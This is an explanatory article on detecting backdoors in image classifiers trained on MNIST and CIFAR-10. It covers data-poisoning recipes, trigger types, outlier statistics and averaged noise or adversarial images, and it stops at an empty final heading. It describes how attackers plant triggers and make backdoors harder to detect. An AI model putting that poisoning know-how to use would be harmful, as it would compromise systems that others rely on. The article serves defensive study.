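# Detecting backdoored image classifiers by averaged images and by outlier statistics, from MNIST to CIFAR-10

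## How a backdoor is planted and how an outlier is measured

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. It might label a scanned digit as one of the ten numerals, or a photograph as "ship" or "frog". Its makers train the network on a set of labelled pictures, the training set, by adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until its answers match the labels. A backdoor, or Trojan, is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in the network during this process. The classifier behaves normally on ordinary pictures, but when a picture contains a certain pattern, the trigger, it answers with a class that the attacker chose in advance.

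Backdoors matter because many people use classifiers they did not train. Training takes a lot of computing, so users hire a firm to do it, or download a finished network and adapt it. An inspector examining the finished network for a backdoor does not know what the trigger looks like and usually has never seen a picture that contains it. One way to search is by eye. The inspector collects the noise or adversarial images (pictures altered to fool the classifier) that the network assigns to each class, averages them into a "bias map" for that class, and looks for a shape that does not belong there. The other way is to compute a number for every class and check whether one class is unusually far from the rest.

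### One patch and one changed label

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) sets out the recipe that most later work follows. Suppose an attacker wants handwritten sevens to be classified as fours. He copies some of the sevens in the training set, adds a few bright pixels to the bottom right corner of each copy, changes the label from 7 to 4, and puts the copies back in the training set. Then he trains the network as usual. The altered copies do not interfere with the clean images because, as Gu and colleagues checked, that corner is dark in every clean image. Bright pixels there therefore always go with the false label, and the network learns to use them as a cue.

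They ran this attack for all 90 ordered pairs of different digits, with a single bright pixel as the trigger. An honestly trained network of the same design classified 99.5% of clean digits correctly. The backdoored networks' error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that network's, and for some pairs it was slightly lower. On digits with the bright pixel, they gave the attacker's chosen label at least 99.91% of the time. A buyer who tests a backdoored network on held-out clean images would not notice the backdoor, because none of those images carries the trigger. The attack also worked on road signs. A sign detector trained with a yellow square as the trigger classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck to it.

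In the digit example, 7 is the source class (the true class of the images that carry the trigger) and 4 is the target class (the class the backdoored classifier assigns to them). A one-to-one backdoor works on only one source class, while an all-to-one backdoor sends triggered images of every class to the same target. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, describe any such attack as a set of ordered pairs (source, target) in which no source has two targets. With ten classes, a one-to-one backdoor has one pair and an all-to-one backdoor has nine. Gu and colleagues also tried an all-to-all backdoor, in which the trigger makes the classifier label every digit as the next one. Every class is then a target, which makes the backdoor harder to find by looking for a single odd class.

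A one-to-one backdoor can affect more classes than the one the attacker meant to change. For example, a network trained to classify sevens with a patch as fours will often classify other digits with the patch as fours too, because no training image shows those digits with the patch and their correct labels. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, call this collateral damage. They show that an attacker can reduce it by adding correctly labeled images of the other classes with the trigger to the training set, and they report that the resulting backdoor is substantially harder to detect.

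*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definitions of two rates that describe the strength of an attack. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the trained network assigns to the target class. In the digit experiments, a higher poisoning rate lowered the error on triggered images but raised it on clean ones. Gu and colleagues found that a poisoning rate of 10% was enough. Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019), in *NeuronInspect*, used a rate of 1% to plant test backdoors in digit and traffic-sign classifiers.

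### Triggers other than a patch

The patch is the simplest trigger to describe and, as it turns out, one of the easier ones to find. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, write the common pixel triggers as short formulas. Let x be the clean image, u the attacker's pattern, and m a mask that equals 1 at the pixels the trigger occupies and 0 elsewhere, with all products taken pixel by pixel. The triggers that matter for detection are these:

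- A patch replaces a small block of pixels outright: x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·u.
- A blend mixes the pattern in faintly, often over the whole picture: x′ = (1 − αm)·x + αm·u, with α near 0. A close relative adds a weak perturbation v to the image, x′ = x + v, and clips the result to the permitted range of pixel values.
- A warp bends the picture slightly and pastes nothing onto it. The best-known example is WaNet, from 2021.
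- An input-specific trigger differs from picture to picture, because the attacker has trained a second network to draw a new one for each.
- A clean-label attack leaves every label correct. The attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, often after blurring away the features that identify them, so that a person who checks the labels finds no mistake.

The last item is a way of labelling rather than a trigger shape, and an attacker can combine it with several of the others. The differences matter because an inspector who searches for small patches may miss a warp. Computing one number per class is appealing partly because some such numbers do not depend on how the trigger is added to the image.

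### MNIST and CIFAR-10

Most of the experiments use one of two public image collections, MNIST or CIFAR-10. MNIST contains handwritten digits in greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers each. The digit is centred and bright on a dark background, and the margins are almost always black. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each, in ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 5,000 training images per class. A CIFAR-10 bird may be large or small, may face either way, and may have sky, leaves or a hand behind it, so no part of the frame is reliably blank. A bright corner pixel that would be unique among MNIST digits is common in photographs, and this difference causes many of the problems that arise when a method is moved from one collection to the other.

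### What the inspector has to work with

In the most favorable case, the inspector has the training set, including the poisoned images. Some of these images contain the trigger, but nobody has marked which ones, so the inspector has to find the odd images within a class.

More often the inspector gets only the finished network. Yang and colleagues give the example of a government agency that buys a trained system with no right to see its training data. *MM-BD*, by Wang and colleagues, adds the example of an old system whose training data nobody can find any more. Such an inspector can usually read the weights and so compute how each pixel affects each class score. Many methods, including *Neural Cleanse* by Wang, Yao and colleagues, also require a small set of clean, correctly labelled images, which the inspector can collect independently. The two trigger-searching procedures that Xiang and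 colleagues used needed 10 and 20 clean images per class, while MM-BD needs none. With the least access, the inspector can only submit images and read the answers, as with a classifier that runs on someone else's server.

Reference models, which are networks for the same task that are known to be clean, would also help a great deal. With a few of them, an inspector could measure what clean networks look like and set a detection threshold accordingly. Wang and colleagues rule this out in *MM-BD*, arguing that anyone who had a clean network for the task would simply use it. That is reasonable for a buyer, though a laboratory that tests networks professionally might still find it worthwhile to train some. Most detectors that compute one number per class are likewise designed to work without reference models.

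### Measuring how odd one class is

Without reference models, the inspector has to compare the suspect network's classes with one another, using a class statistic, which is one number computed in the same way for each class. Yang and colleagues observe that otherwise quite different detectors solve one optimisation problem per class, obtain one number from each, and report a backdoor when one class's number is a significant outlier. A backdoor into class 4 should shift the number for class 4 and leave the other nine roughly unchanged, so those nine show what is normal for a class that isn't a backdoor target. This requires that most classes aren't targets. Neural Cleanse explicitly relies on this assumption, and an all-to-all backdoor violates it.

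"Outlier" can mean a discordant value or a contaminant. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) defines a discordant value as one that looks surprising next to the others, and a contaminant as one that comes from a different source. In its example, nineteen of twenty measurements are about 7.5 and one is 17.64. The 17.64 is clearly suspect, but an investigation finds that a wrongly set instrument produced four of the readings, including three that look ordinary. Someone inspecting a classifier wants to find contaminants but can see only discordance, so they may miss a backdoored class that looks ordinary or flag a clean class that stands out for some other reason.

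Some measure of "surprising" is needed. The one that Neural Cleanse made common in this field is the anomaly index, which rests on the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Take the median of the class statistics. Take the distance of each statistic from that median. The median of those distances is the MAD. The anomaly index of a class is then

|value − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant expresses the index in standard deviations. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations, and multiplying it by 1/0.6745 = 1.4826 gives the standard deviation. An index of 2 therefore means roughly two standard deviations from the centre, provided that the classes the backdoor doesn't target follow a normal distribution.

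Suppose a ten-class network gives the values 62, 58, 71, 66, 12, 69, 60, 74, 64 and 67, and that small values are suspicious. Sorted, the values are 12, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 67, 69, 71 and 74, so the median is 65, halfway between 64 and 66. The sorted distances from 65 are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 53. Their median, the MAD, is 4.5. The fifth class, whose value is 12, has an anomaly index of 53 / (1.4826 × 4.5), or about 7.9. The next highest index is 1.3, for the class whose value is 74.

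The more familiar calculation, with the mean and the standard deviation, gives a much weaker result. The 12 lowers the mean from 65.7 to 60.3 and raises the standard deviation from 5.2 to 17.7, so it lies only 2.7 standard deviations from the mean. Making the outlier more extreme hardly increases this distance, as the last column shows.

| Centre and spread used | Centre | Spread | Score of the 12 | Score if the 12 were 0 |
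|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 60.3 | 17.7 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Median and 1.4826 × MAD | 65 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 9.7 |

The largest possible score among n values is (n − 1)/√n, a formula the website Statistics By Jim gives in a warning about small datasets. For ten values, the limit is 2.85. Suppose nine values are equal and the tenth is lower by d. The mean drops by d/10, which leaves the tenth value 0.9d below the mean, and the standard deviation (dividing by n − 1) is 0.316d. The ratio is therefore 2.85 for any d. An inspector who used the textbook rule of three standard deviations on a ten-class network would never raise an alarm, however strong the backdoor.

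The median and the MAD have no such ceiling, because a single extreme value can move them only slightly. They fail once about half of the classes are abnormal. The index also measures distance relative to the scatter of the other classes, so a trivial difference can produce a high score if the clean classes have very similar values. With a median of 65 and a MAD of 0.5, a class at 62 would score 4. The raw values are therefore worth checking along with the index.

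Papers also differ in how they write the index. Huang and colleagues describe it as the deviation divided by the MAD and don't mention the constant. If taken literally, that formula would give the 12 a score of 11.8. Scores from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking the formula each one uses.

### False alarms when there are many classes

Inspectors commonly call a network backdoored when the index exceeds 2. A single value drawn from a normal distribution falls more than two standard deviations from the centre, on either side, only 4.6% of the time. But the inspector checks every class and acts on the most extreme value, so the chance of a false alarm for the whole network is higher.

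Iglewicz and Hoaglin work through the same problem with a cutoff of 3. A single standard normal value exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. The probability that the largest value exceeds 3 by chance rises with the number of values, to 1 − (1 − 0.00135)^40 = 0.053 for 40 values and 0.126 for 100.

For ten clean classes and a cut at 2 on both sides, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.9545^10, or about 37%. An inspector can lower this by counting only outliers in the direction a backdoor would cause. If a backdoor makes the statistic small, an unusually large value is no evidence of one, so Huang and colleagues count only the low side. The chance of falsely flagging a clean network then falls to about 21%. This chance grows quickly with the number of classes, reaching about 63% for the 43 kinds of sign in GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset that many of these papers use.

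These percentages assume normal data with a known centre and spread. In practice, an inspector must estimate both from the same ten numbers, and clean classes may not follow a normal curve. The clean MNIST network that Huang and colleagues examined scored 1.77, not far below the cutoff. Xiang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse with its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, and it correctly passed only six of their ten clean CIFAR-10 networks. Ten networks are too few to measure the rate precisely, but bad luck is not a plausible explanation, because a true rate of 5% would produce four or more false alarms in ten only about once in a thousand experiments.

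One remedy is to raise the threshold as the number of comparisons grows. Xiang and colleagues set it so that the largest of N clean values, assumed to be normally distributed, exceeds it with probability at most β. With β at 5%, the one-sided threshold is about 2.57 for ten values and 3.04 for 43. Testing each ordered pair of ten classes separately takes 90 tests and raises the threshold to about 3.25.

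The same calculation can run in the other direction and produce a probability instead of a verdict. Let F(x) be the chance that the statistic of a clean class is no larger than x. If K clean classes are independent, all of them stay at or below x with probability F(x)^K. The p-value of the largest observed value x, which is the chance that a clean network would produce a maximum at least that large, is therefore

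1 − F(x)^K.

Suppose a classifier has ten classes, large values are suspicious, and the largest value lies 2.3 standard deviations above the centre. A single value would be at least that large with a probability of about 1.1%, but as the largest of ten it has a p-value of about 10%. Most statisticians would not treat that as evidence of anything, although a threshold of 2 would have flagged the value. If small values are suspicious, the inspector can use 1 − (1 − F(x))^K for the smallest, or take reciprocals and test the largest.

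The inspector does not know F and has to estimate it. In *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues set the largest value aside, fit a distribution (a gamma, for instance) to the remaining K − 1, and report a backdoor when the p-value falls below 0.05. Their formula has the exponent K − 1 where the argument above gives K. With ten classes the difference is small, and at F(x) = 0.995 the p-value is 0.044 instead of 0.049. In a clean network the largest value comes from the same distribution as the others, so a curve fitted without it tends to underestimate the upper tail. Both choices make the p-value somewhat too small, so the real false alarm rate is likely to be above the nominal 5%. The classes are also not fully independent, since they share one network and compete for the same images.

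An extreme outlier stands out under any sensible choice of F. The class with the value 12, for example, has a p-value of about 10^−14 under a normal curve, though the exponent shouldn't be trusted. For a class with an index of 2.5, however, the verdict depends on the shape of F's tail, which the inspector has had to guess from nine numbers.

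## Averaged images on MNIST

Psychologists used averaged noise to study human vision long before anyone used it to inspect neural networks. In a typical experiment, a person looks at one of two faint pictures under heavy visual noise and reports which one it is. In some trials the noise resembles one of the pictures and biases the answer toward it. The experimenter sorts the noise patterns by the person's answer and averages each group. Over thousands of trials, the parts of the noise unrelated to the answers cancel, leaving a rough picture of what the person was looking for, called a classification image.

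Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied the technique to classifiers, which can complete a million trials in minutes. They trained a small convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the picture) on MNIST until it classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly. Then they fed it a million images of white noise, in which every pixel takes a random value independently of the others, and averaged the images the network assigned to each digit. They call these averages classification images or bias maps. They found the maps for 0 to 7 very easy to match to their digits by eye. When they fed all ten maps back into the network, it classified each one correctly except the map for 8, which it labelled 2.

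### The patch in the average

Borji and Lin then planted backdoors in two more networks of the same design. For the first, they took half of the zeros in the training set, put an x-shaped patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the top left corner, and relabelled them as ones. For the second, they put a c-shaped patch in the top right corner of half of the eights and relabelled them as nines. Both networks classified clean digits almost perfectly and misclassified all the patched digits. Their white-noise averages looked much like those of the clean network, but each had a strong new spot where the patch had been. A similar test on CIFAR-10 also revealed a patch.

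They compared this with a more direct measurement, each pixel's average effect on the network's error over the training images. This also had a mark at the patch's position, but a fainter one.

The second patch showed up even though the attack concerned eights and white noise contains none. The likely reason is the collateral damage described earlier, since the patch pushes the network towards 9 on any picture, including noise. An attacker who limited the collateral damage might therefore also keep the patch out of the averages. Borji and Lin did not test this.

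An inspector could also skip the averaging and count how often the network predicts each class. *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware* (2020) describes a test of this kind, which adds more and more noise to ordinary images and tracks the network's predictions. In its example, noise had little effect on the clean network, while the backdoored network's predictions moved towards the target class. With pure noise, though, even a clean network can heavily favour one class. In the conference version of their paper, Borji and Lin (2020) report that their clean MNIST network classified 9,151,544 noise images as an 8 and 326 as a 1. (The counts for the ten digits add up to ten million, although the text gives the total as one million.) An inspector who treated a heavily favoured class as a sign of a backdoor would have wrongly flagged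 8 as the target class.

### Why the average contains the trigger

The effect is easiest to derive for a linear classifier with two answers. Suppose it multiplies each pixel of an image x by a weight, adds up the products to get a score w·x, and answers "yes" when the score is positive. Suppose also that each noise pixel is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s.

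Split each noise image into two parts, one along the direction of w and one perpendicular to it. Only the part along w affects the score. Call its length t, counted as negative when it points away from w. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so t is normally distributed with standard deviation s, and it is independent of the perpendicular part. Keeping only the "yes" images means keeping those with t > 0. This selection does nothing to the perpendicular part, which therefore averages to zero. The average of t is the mean of the upper half of a normal distribution, s × √(2/π), or about 0.80s. The average "yes" image is therefore

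s × √(2/π) × w/|w|.

This image is a copy of the weights, scaled to a fixed overall size. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, the copy is added to a uniform grey. A pixel that the classifier treats as evidence for "yes" appears bright, whether it belongs to the shape of the digit or to a trigger.

The formula also shows roughly how many images an inspector needs. If the weights for all 784 pixels of an MNIST image are equally large, each entry of w/|w| has size 1/√784 = 1/28, and each pixel of the average differs from plain grey by 0.80s/28, or about 0.0285s. The random error in each pixel of an average of n images is s/√n. For 10,000 images this is 0.01s, so the difference from grey is almost three times the error. That is enough for a shape to appear, especially since the eye pools neighbouring pixels. With 1,000 images, the error would slightly exceed the difference.

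A trigger should give a stronger signal than this, because its few pixels need large weights to change the classifier's answer on their own. Suppose nine trigger pixels each have five times the weight of each of the other 775. Then |w| is √(775 + 9 × 25) = 31.6 times the ordinary weight, and the signal is 0.126s at a trigger pixel and 0.025s elsewhere.

| Images in the class | Random error per pixel | Signal ÷ error, ordinary pixel | Signal ÷ error, trigger pixel |
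|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032s | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.010s | 2.5 | 12.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.003s | 8.0 | 39.9 |

In this example the trigger becomes visible well before the digit does.

These figures assume that noise splits evenly between the two answers, but the MNIST network's split was far from even. A rare answer has fewer images to average, but each contains more of the weight pattern, because only noise with an unusually high score receives that answer. If the threshold for a linear score is set so that one noise image in 30,000 exceeds it, roughly the share classified as 1, the factor rises from 0.80 to about 4.2. With equal weights, 326 such images give a signal 2.7 times the error, nearly as good as 10,000 images from an even split. For an answer given to 91.5% of the noise images, as 8 was, the factor drops to 0.17, because the average of nearly all the noise is close to plain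 grey. This may partly explain why the map for 8 was hard to read.

Borji and Lin report that the maps began to look like digits with around 10,000 noise images. If that means 10,000 in total, it is hard to reconcile with their counts, because at the printed rates the network would label about four of those images 0 and most likely none of them 1. About 100 images were enough when they came from a generator trained on MNIST just long enough to produce noise with faint digit-like structure. The inspector then needs some pictures from the task, but not their labels.

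### Where the linear argument stops

A convolutional network isn't linear, so the derivation is only a guide. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*, a paper on how observers find targets in noisy images, states that a classification image is an unbiased estimate of the observer's template if the observer is linear, but may be distorted otherwise, with the amount of distortion depending on how nonlinear the observer is.

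In an extreme case, averaging could hide a trigger completely. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when two particular pixels are both brighter than average or both darker than average. Each pixel is then bright in half of the "yes" images and dark in the other half, so both average to grey, and the averages show no trace of the rule however many images the inspector collects. A bright patch is easier to find because each of its pixels probably raises the target's score by itself.

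An average can also be faithful without looking like a digit. Borji and Lin repeated the experiment with logistic regression, a linear classifier that scored 92.46% on MNIST, and its maps did not resemble digits. They then used the maps as templates, assigning each test digit to the class whose map had the largest dot product with it. The logistic regression maps classified 47.6% of the digits correctly, compared with 25.8% for the convolutional network's maps and 10% expected from guessing. The maps that were harder to read carried more information about the digits, so the lack of a visible digit doesn't mean that the averaging has failed.

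### Adversarial images instead of noise

White noise wastes most of its trials, because almost none of the images come close to what the network responds to. Borji (2020), in *Adversarial examples are useful too!*, had the network's own gradients do the searching. He used the fast gradient sign method, a standard way of making adversarial images, and applied it several times in a row. Let J(x, c) be the loss, a number that is large when the network's answer to image x is far from class c. Each step is

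x ← clip(x − ε × sign(∇ₓ J(x, target))).

The gradient ∇ₓ J measures how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The update moves every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction lowers the loss for the target class. Clipping keeps pixel values within the permitted range.

For a linear score, the weights determine the gradient, so a single step gives the sign of every weight without sampling error. White noise can only estimate those signs from thousands of images, but it requires only the network's outputs, while the gradient method requires the inspector to have access to the weights. The update also discards the size of the gradient, so an important pixel moves no further in one step than an unimportant one. A trigger can still stand out if its pixels move in the same direction in nearly every image while the others move in both directions.

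Borji's Algorithm I works as follows:

1. Choose a target class and a starting image.
2. Apply the update a fixed number of times, usually ten.
3. Have the network classify the result, and record the image under the class that the network gives it, which may differ from the intended target.
4. Repeat for many starting images and for every target class, and average the images recorded under each class.
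5. Do the same with a clean reference model.

He tried three kinds of starting image: a blank picture, white noise, and unlabelled digits.

To test this, he trained a network on clean MNIST and kept it as the reference model. He then added a patch to 2,000 randomly chosen images of one digit, changed their labels to another digit, left the source digit's other images unchanged, and trained the network further on the modified data. He did this for four pairs of digits: 8 to 9, 0 to 3, 4 to 7 and 2 to 5. All the networks, clean and backdoored, scored well above 95% on clean digits, and the backdoored ones classified almost all patched images of the source digit as the target digit.

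For the attack from 8 to 9, a single blank image per target class was enough to reveal the trigger. The maps resembled digits, and the map for 9 had a bright trigger in its top right corner, where the clean model's map was dark. The maps for the other digits were similar in the two models. Borji also tried 1,000 samples per class, starting from digits and from noise, with ε at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. He got the most attractive maps from real digits with ε at 0.1, and the other three attacks gave similar results. With ten classes, this takes 10,000 adversarial images, whereas he and Lin had used millions of noise images. Each adversarial image needs ten gradient computations, so the saving in computing time is smaller than the saving in images, but still large.

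### Finding the source class

Algorithm I reveals the target of the backdoor but not its source. Borji's Algorithm II runs through all 90 ordered pairs of different digits and changes the update to

x ← clip(x − ε × sign(∇ₓ (J(x, target) − J(x, source)))).

This pushes the image towards one class and away from another, called the "source" class here. The starting image can be of any class or none. The network classifies each resulting image, and Borji averages the images separately for each combination of source and predicted class.

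If J is the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss for class c is −z_c + log Σ exp(z_k), where z_c is the network's raw score, or logit, for class c and the sum runs over all classes. The second term is the same for both losses, so it cancels, and the difference is z_source − z_target. The new update therefore raises the target's score relative to the source's and does not depend on the scores of the other eight classes.

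In the network with a backdoor from 8 to 9, the patch raises the score for 9, so it should appear whenever 9 is the target. In Borji's grid of maps, the column for 9 did show the c-shaped patch for the various source classes. The patch also appeared in some of the maps made by pushing away from 8 towards other digits. Borji suggests that this may be a by-product of optimising to lower one class's score and raise another's at the same time. A simpler possibility is that training on patched eights labelled 9 led the network to lower its score for 8 when the patch is present. Under either explanation, an inspector who checks both the rows and the columns can work out that the attack turns eights into nines.

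This takes more effort than Algorithm I. Ninety pairs with 1,000 samples each would require 90,000 adversarial images, and someone has to look at a grid of 90 maps.

### Moving patches and faint triggers

Averaging works best on a fixed patch, because its pixels coincide in every image. In a second experiment, Borji put the patch at a random position in each poisoned image, avoiding the digit. The map for 9 contained c-shaped marks all over. This is less tidy than one bright corner, but an ordinary 9 has no such marks, so a person could still recognise the backdoor. The images are now divided among many patch positions, and Borji expects more samples to make the marks clearer.

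His third experiment used two changes that are hard to see. One doubled the brightness of the whole digit, and the other added a randomly chosen image of the target class at a tenth of its strength. The resulting maps were unclear. Borji thought the map for 9 differed most from the clean model's, but said this needed further investigation.

This result is weak evidence either way, because the attacks mostly failed. The network classified only a tiny fraction of the altered eights as nines, and an averaged image can't show a rule that the network has barely learned. The second change also had no fixed pattern, since the faint 9 was different each time. The experiment therefore leaves open whether adversarial averages would reveal a faint trigger that works reliably, such as one fixed overlay that makes the network classify nearly every image as the target class.

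### Distance to a clean model

Inspecting every map by eye is impractical when a network has hundreds of classes, so Borji also tried computing a statistic for each class. He used the Euclidean distance between the bias maps of the backdoored and clean models, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at all 784 pixels.

In the four attacks with a fixed patch, the distance peaked at either the source or the target class. A random peak would fall on one of those two classes one time in five, so this is unlikely to be luck. But an inspector who doesn't know the attack can't tell from the peak which of the two it is. With patches at random positions, the charts had more spikes and revealed the affected classes only in some cases. With the two faint changes, Borji found some support for his impression that the map for 9 had changed most. He did not set a threshold for calling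 a network backdoored or report the distances between two clean networks, which would show how high a peak can be without a backdoor.

The distance also ignores whether the changed pixels are close together, which is what makes a patch obvious to a person. A patch that brightens nine pixels by 0.5 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, contributes √(9 × 0.25) = 1.5 to the distance. A nearly invisible difference of 0.05 at every pixel contributes √(784 × 0.0025) = 1.4. Random error in the averages also adds to the distance. If pixel values vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the maximum on this scale, two maps of 1,000 images each will be about 0.6 apart by chance alone, and two maps of 100 images each about 2.0 apart. Algorithm I records each image under the class the network predicts, so some classes may receive few images, and one of them could have the largest distance for that reason alone.

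The main limitation is that the method needs a suitable clean model for comparison. Borji envisions an inspector who has the clean network from which the suspect one was fine-tuned. His experiment closely matches that case, since each backdoored network was a further-trained copy of the clean model he compared it with. Two networks trained from scratch would probably differ more, although Borji notes that the maps of his clean models changed little between experiments. A general-purpose base network would not be enough, since it has no output, and therefore no map, for each digit.

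Most inspectors have no clean copy of the network. They could compare the suspect network's ten maps with one another, but those maps differ mainly because the digits differ. The map of a 1 is far from the map of an 8 in any network, and a nine-pixel patch adds little to that distance.

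## The same averages on CIFAR-10

Borji tested adversarial averages only on MNIST. For more complex datasets such as CIFAR, he wrote that outlier detection or other quantitative methods "might be necessary", and that natural scenes would take further work. This was a conjecture, since he reported no experiment on CIFAR-10. An earlier paper by Borji and Lin does include one. They put an H-shaped patch in the top right corner of half the bird pictures in the training set, about 2,500, and labelled them as cats. The trained network behaved normally on clean photographs, but its white-noise averages revealed the tampering.

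Averaging can therefore work on CIFAR-10, but how often it works is unknown. This test covered one network, and the attack used a conspicuous patch in a fixed place and many poisoned images.

### Maps that look like nothing in particular

Borji and Lin made the CIFAR-10 maps from a million colour noise images. A clean network's maps looked like their classes on MNIST and on a similar set of small greyscale clothing pictures, but not on CIFAR-10. Borji and Lin write in their abstract that the maps resemble the classes on all the datasets they tried, but they make this exception in the body of the paper. They suggest that alignment may be the reason. The top stroke of a 7 crosses roughly the same pixels in most MNIST images, whereas no pixel is reliably part of the horse in CIFAR-10's horse pictures.

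A map can carry information even when it shows nothing recognizable. To measure how much, they used the maps as templates for classifying test images, as they had on MNIST. They did the same with the average of the real training images in each class, and with maps made from structured noise (random mixtures of small striped patterns, in proportions taken from real images).

| Template for each class | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
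|---|---|---|
| Average of white noise | 25.8% | 23.71% |
| Average of structured noise | 35.5% | 21.67% |
| Average of real training images | 63.1% | 28.69% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% |

The white-noise maps are about equally informative on the two datasets, but there is a large drop in the third row. An average digit is a fairly good template for that digit, while an average photograph of a cat is a poor template for cats, only slightly better than the noise map. So the CIFAR-10 maps are hard to read mostly because a class of photographs has no typical picture that a map could resemble. Borji and Lin similarly note that even the mean images of natural scenes don't show sharp objects. A few, such as the frog, are easier to guess than others.

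This leaves the inspector with nothing to compare the map against. Anyone who sees the MNIST map for 9 can tell that a bright c in the corner is not part of the digit, but nobody knows what the map for "cat" should look like. An H is still noticeable because it is a letter, but a small square of random colours could pass for one more blotch.

### Averages of noise

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, compared with 784 for an MNIST image, and this weakens the signal at each one. In the linear example on MNIST, each pixel of the average differed from plain grey by 0.80s/√784, or 0.0285s, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. On CIFAR-10, the difference is 0.80s/√3,072, or 0.0144s, about half as much. The random error is the same, so the inspector needs about four times as many images for an equally clear map.

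That is a modest amount of computation, and it cannot by itself explain the unreadable maps. If a million noise images divided evenly among ten classes, each class would get 100,000, the random error would be 0.0032s, and the signal would be more than four times as large. A patch would be clearer still. In a colour image, a patch of 3 by 3 pixels has 27 values. If each has five times the weight of an ordinary value, as in the MNIST example, the signal is about 0.065s inside the patch and 0.013s elsewhere, or 21 and 4 times the error.

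Non-linearity degrades the averages more. A network that recognises horses facing either way needs at least two templates, and outputs "horse" when either one fits. The average of the noise images it classifies as horses is then a mixture of the templates, and details that differ between them cancel out. Contrast causes the same problem. A dark cat on a pale sofa and a pale cat on a dark one have similar outlines, but the pixels just inside the outline are dark in one picture and bright in the other. A network that responds to both will produce an average close to grey along that outline, much as the rule about two matching pixels did not show up in the MNIST averages.

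This cancellation largely doesn't affect a fixed patch, because the patch has the same colours at the same pixels in every poisoned image. The network can therefore learn it as a single template. This would explain how the averages could show a legible H without a legible cat.

One way to avoid the cancellation is to measure how pixels vary together instead of their average brightness. Spike-triggered covariance, a technique from neuroscience, does this, but Borji and Lin leave it to future work. It would expose the two-pixel rule, since the two pixels agree in every "yes" image. But CIFAR-10 has about 4.7 million distinct covariances per class, too many to inspect by eye.

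Another difficulty with datasets that have many classes is that a network may assign no images to some of them. Borji and Lin gave a million structured-noise images to several networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet152 assigned no images to 564 classes, and two other networks put every image in the same class. If a backdoor's target class is empty, there is no map in which the backdoor could appear. The test was hard because the noise images were 32 by 32 pixels, while the networks had been trained on images of 224 by 224. An inspector who can compute gradients can avoid most empty classes by using them to push images towards each class in turn, as Borji did on MNIST.

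### Averages of training images

An inspector who has the training set can instead average the real images in each class. The result then depends on how many of those images carry the trigger, not on how the network responds to it.

Suppose an attacker adds 50 images with a white patch to a CIFAR-10 class that has 5,000 clean photographs. If the patch has a value of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the clean average at that spot is 0.5, the patch raises the average by 0.5 × 50/5,050, or about 0.005. Each pixel varies across the photographs with a standard deviation of roughly 0.25, so the standard error of the average is 0.25/√5,050, or about 0.0035. The shift is only 1.4 times the standard error, which could easily be chance. It is also little more than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale, too small for anyone to see.

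On MNIST, 50 patched images among 6,000 clean ones raise the average in a black corner by about 0.008. This increase is also faint, but the corner is black in almost every clean digit, so the standard error there is close to zero. An inspector who brightens the average will see the patch on a nearly black background.

The outcome on CIFAR-10 changes quickly as the attacker adds more poisoned images. The poisoning rate understates the effect because they all go into one class.

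| Poisoned images added | Poisoning rate | Share of the target class | Shift at a patch pixel | Shift ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.005 | 1.4 |
| 500 | 1% | 9% | 0.045 | 13 |
| 1,667 | 3% | 25% | 0.125 | 41 |
| 2,500 | 5% | 33% | 0.167 | 58 |

Borji moved 2,000 patched digits into a target class of about 6,000, so they made up roughly 25% of it. At that proportion, a white patch would also be clearly visible in a CIFAR-10 average, because it would brighten its pixels by 32 of the 256 levels. The birds with the H made up a third of the images labelled "cat". Both backdoors were therefore easy to detect for anyone with the training set, and recent tests often use much lower poisoning rates.

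At these low rates, a program that looks for sharp edges in the averaged image might find a patch that no person could see. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so the random errors in their averages are similar too. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.95, the difference between two neighbouring averages has a standard error of about 0.0011. The step at the edge of the patch is 0.005, more than four times that. This is only a calculation, and a real test would have to allow for sharp edges that clean averages contain by chance.

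Averages of noise may also work better at low poisoning rates, because they depend on how strongly the trained network responds to the trigger. A network can learn a trigger thoroughly from a small share of the training set, so the patch could be visible in the noise average even when it is too faint to see in the training average. This is a guess, because Borji and Lin did not test a lightly poisoned CIFAR-10 network.

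### Triggers that cancel out

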